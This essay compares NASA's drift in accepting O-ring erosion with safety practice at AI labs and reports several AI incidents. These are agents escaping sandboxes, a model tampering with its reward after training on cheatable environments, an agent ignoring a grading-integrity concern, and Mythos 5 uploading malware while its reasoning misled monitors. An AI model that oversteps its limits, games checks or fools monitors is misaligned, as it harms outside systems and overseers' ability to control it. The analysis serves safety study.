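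The interruptions before these scandals are more persuasive. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model, partly because the model had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of those in use, and restored the flagged ones only after repairs. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI had also paused internal access to a long-running model that kept trying to get around its restrictions. In each case staff treated unexpected behaviour as a reason to stop, which NASA did not do after it first found erosion.

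Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures and said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. After further tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it should not have relied on the models' stated beliefs. NASA's engineers also first blamed a local, fixable cause, a hole in the putty, but years later they still treated erosion mainly as a putty problem.

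Most of these changes look like learning by Barkett and colleagues' test, because they followed new safety information and made the rules stricter. Anthropic's broader commitments are harder to judge. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi describes an exchange between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with a list of costly safety decisions, including delaying the model Mythos. Both can be right, because a company can become stricter about faults its staff have found while giving itself more freedom to decide whether to continue.

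There was also pressure to move fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, while Amodei was calling for a slowdown and the company was preparing to go public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold can loosen the limit in practice without changing the written rule.

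Outside oversight was weak, but at Anthropic it seems to have been getting stronger. The company could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it removed nothing. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

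The 2026 record therefore supports part of Barkett and colleagues' argument. Companies worked under pressure and lost warnings between teams, but nobody has yet documented a safety limit shifting step by step at one of them, as Vaughan did for the O-rings.

### How agents could acquire the same habits

Safety limits in an AI-run organization could drift without any human motive if its agents treated what had worked before as a guide to what was allowed. At NASA, people remembered earlier decisions and could find them on old review charts. An agent with no memory of earlier tasks would have to get its precedents from shared notes, logs or training.

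Shared notes can pass on techniques, and OpenAI's agents used them to build on one another's discoveries. In another case, OpenAI had told its long-running model to post the results of a programming competition only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the competition's instructions asked for a public entry on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran, and posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already used its method. A model from Anthropic also used the method and credited the source.

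An unauthorized act had contributed to other people's ordinary work. But only the technique spread, not a belief that agents may leave their sandboxes. Agents might find "approved last time" in a log and approve something slightly worse. This is conjecture, but it is plausible because models readily defer to what they read.

The evidence about training is stronger. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed hidden files, network settings and the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Training then reinforced this behaviour.

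Anthropic tested the effect of such training directly by comparing a model trained on 80 real RL environments that allowed cheating with the same model before that training. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The earlier version did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic chose the environments because they were faulty, so the experiment shows the possible effects of bad training rather than the usual effects of training. It also differs from NASA's drift because the model had been rewarded for cheating, but no reviewer had judged the cheating acceptable.

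The reward for completing a task could also act as production pressure. The test behind the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. In a different test, an agent about to copy a program it was supposed to recreate wondered in its reasoning about a "grading integrity issue", then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

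That agent noticed the problem and went ahead, which is closer to deliberate cheating than to what Vaughan described. She thought pressure had changed what engineers considered serious. Claude Mythos 5 is a better parallel. It uploaded malicious software to a public library while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later showed the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the earlier context, it was much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The long effort to finish the task may have affected how the model interpreted the evidence. But its actions hardly changed when Anthropic made the signs that the system was real clearer, and it stopped only when they were unambiguous, so its stated belief may not have driven its actions.

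Structural secrecy could arise when one agent summarizes its work for another. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so even a single agent can lose a limit it started with. A reviewer may also rely too heavily on the reviewed agent's account. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, those looking for sabotage and recklessness missed the incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. NASA's senior officials similarly relied on the booster specialists.

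A chain of AI agents might also drop uncertainties from their summaries, as happened in NASA's briefings after flight 51-C, though this is conjecture. One reason to expect it comes from *Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024), which uses economic models of communication to argue that reports become less precise as the interests of writer and reader diverge, especially when the reader also evaluates the writer. An agent whose reward depended on a reviewing agent's approval would be in that position. However, McEntire's theory is about human organizations, and he presents no data on AI.

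### A limit that rises with experience

Suppose that each review accepts damage up to 20 percent worse than the worst the system has survived. If the next damage reaches that limit and the system survives again, the limit rises by another 20 percent. After ten such steps, a limit that began at *L*₀ has become:

*L*₁₀ = *L*₀ × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 × *L*₀

No review raised the limit more than 20% beyond past experience, but the limit is now 6.2 times its original value, *L*₀.

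The deepest field-joint erosion before *Challenger*'s last flight was 0.053 inch. Under this rule, a limit that started there would pass 0.125 inch, the deepest cut Thiokol had shown a ring could survive, at the fifth step, and would exceed the ring's full thickness of 0.280 inch at the tenth. The real history was less regular. The 0.053-inch erosion came early, and no field joint eroded more deeply between then and the last flight.

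The rule cannot start from zero, because 20 percent more than no damage is still no damage. Someone has to accept the first damage as an exception, which helps explain why Vaughan gave so much weight to the decision after the second shuttle flight.

Surviving all ten steps would prove little about their safety, as with the shuttle's 24 safe flights. Even if each step carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, about 35 percent of organizations would survive all ten.

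NASA took almost five years to fly the 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last. But AI agents that held a review every hour could loosen a safety limit ten times overnight.

### Why agents might drift less

Developers can also build limits into software that agents cannot change. Such a limit would stay the same however many reviews took place, whereas an instruction in a prompt is less reliable because a model may lose track of it.

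Agents can also read far more of the record than people can. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Vaughan spent years on a much smaller archive, and no shuttle official could have reread every earlier risk assessment before each launch. But Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models, so it could have missed faults that all Claude models fail to recognize.

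Developers can also retest an agent from a clean start, whereas nobody could have returned Thiokol's engineers to their views of 1981 and asked them to judge the damage of 1985. OpenAI replayed, with new safeguards, situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and judged that everything the safeguards missed was of low severity. Anthropic put several models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

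Restarting an agent from scratch removes only what it picked up during a task. Every new copy would still have the habits learned in training, and developers may have to retrain the model or return to an earlier version to remove them. Whether an AI-run organization drifts therefore depends a good deal on its design. The risk is greatest if agents can revise their own safety limits, consult a shared record of past violations that had no bad consequences, and earn rewards only for finishing tasks.

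### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct safeguard is to keep limits out of the agents' control and to require new test results, rather than a history without accidents, before anyone raises them. Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar for the release of AI models. They want positive evidence of safety before each stage, and they want the authority to halt a release to be independent of the authority to ship it. These safeguards would cause delays, some of them unnecessary, because an overly strict limit would stay in place until somebody paid for the tests.

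OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof that Roger Boisjoly faced. When its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. False alarms also interrupt useful work. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less. Each adjustment may be sensible, but together they could gradually loosen the limit unless every new version must still catch the old incidents.

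Reviewing agents should see the original record as well as the summary. Some should judge an agent's actions without reading its reasoning, because a persuasive explanation misled Anthropic's monitors. An organization would then pay for several agents to read the same material, and those with less context would probably raise more false alarms.

To reduce the pressure on agents to finish, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward them for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Agents trained this way might give up on difficult tasks they could have completed. Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm in advance that each task has a solution, which avoids part of this problem but takes preparation time.

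Periodic recertification would take more time and staff. Anthropic's RL freeze lasted about a month, and a separate security effort moved roughly 150 product engineers off their usual work and paused most new product features. An organization that recertified regularly would move more slowly than competitors that did not.

Outside reviewers are less likely to share a company's habits, but they need access to its confidential records and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. In a pilot review of OpenAI's systems, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs and would need time and access for another review to do so.
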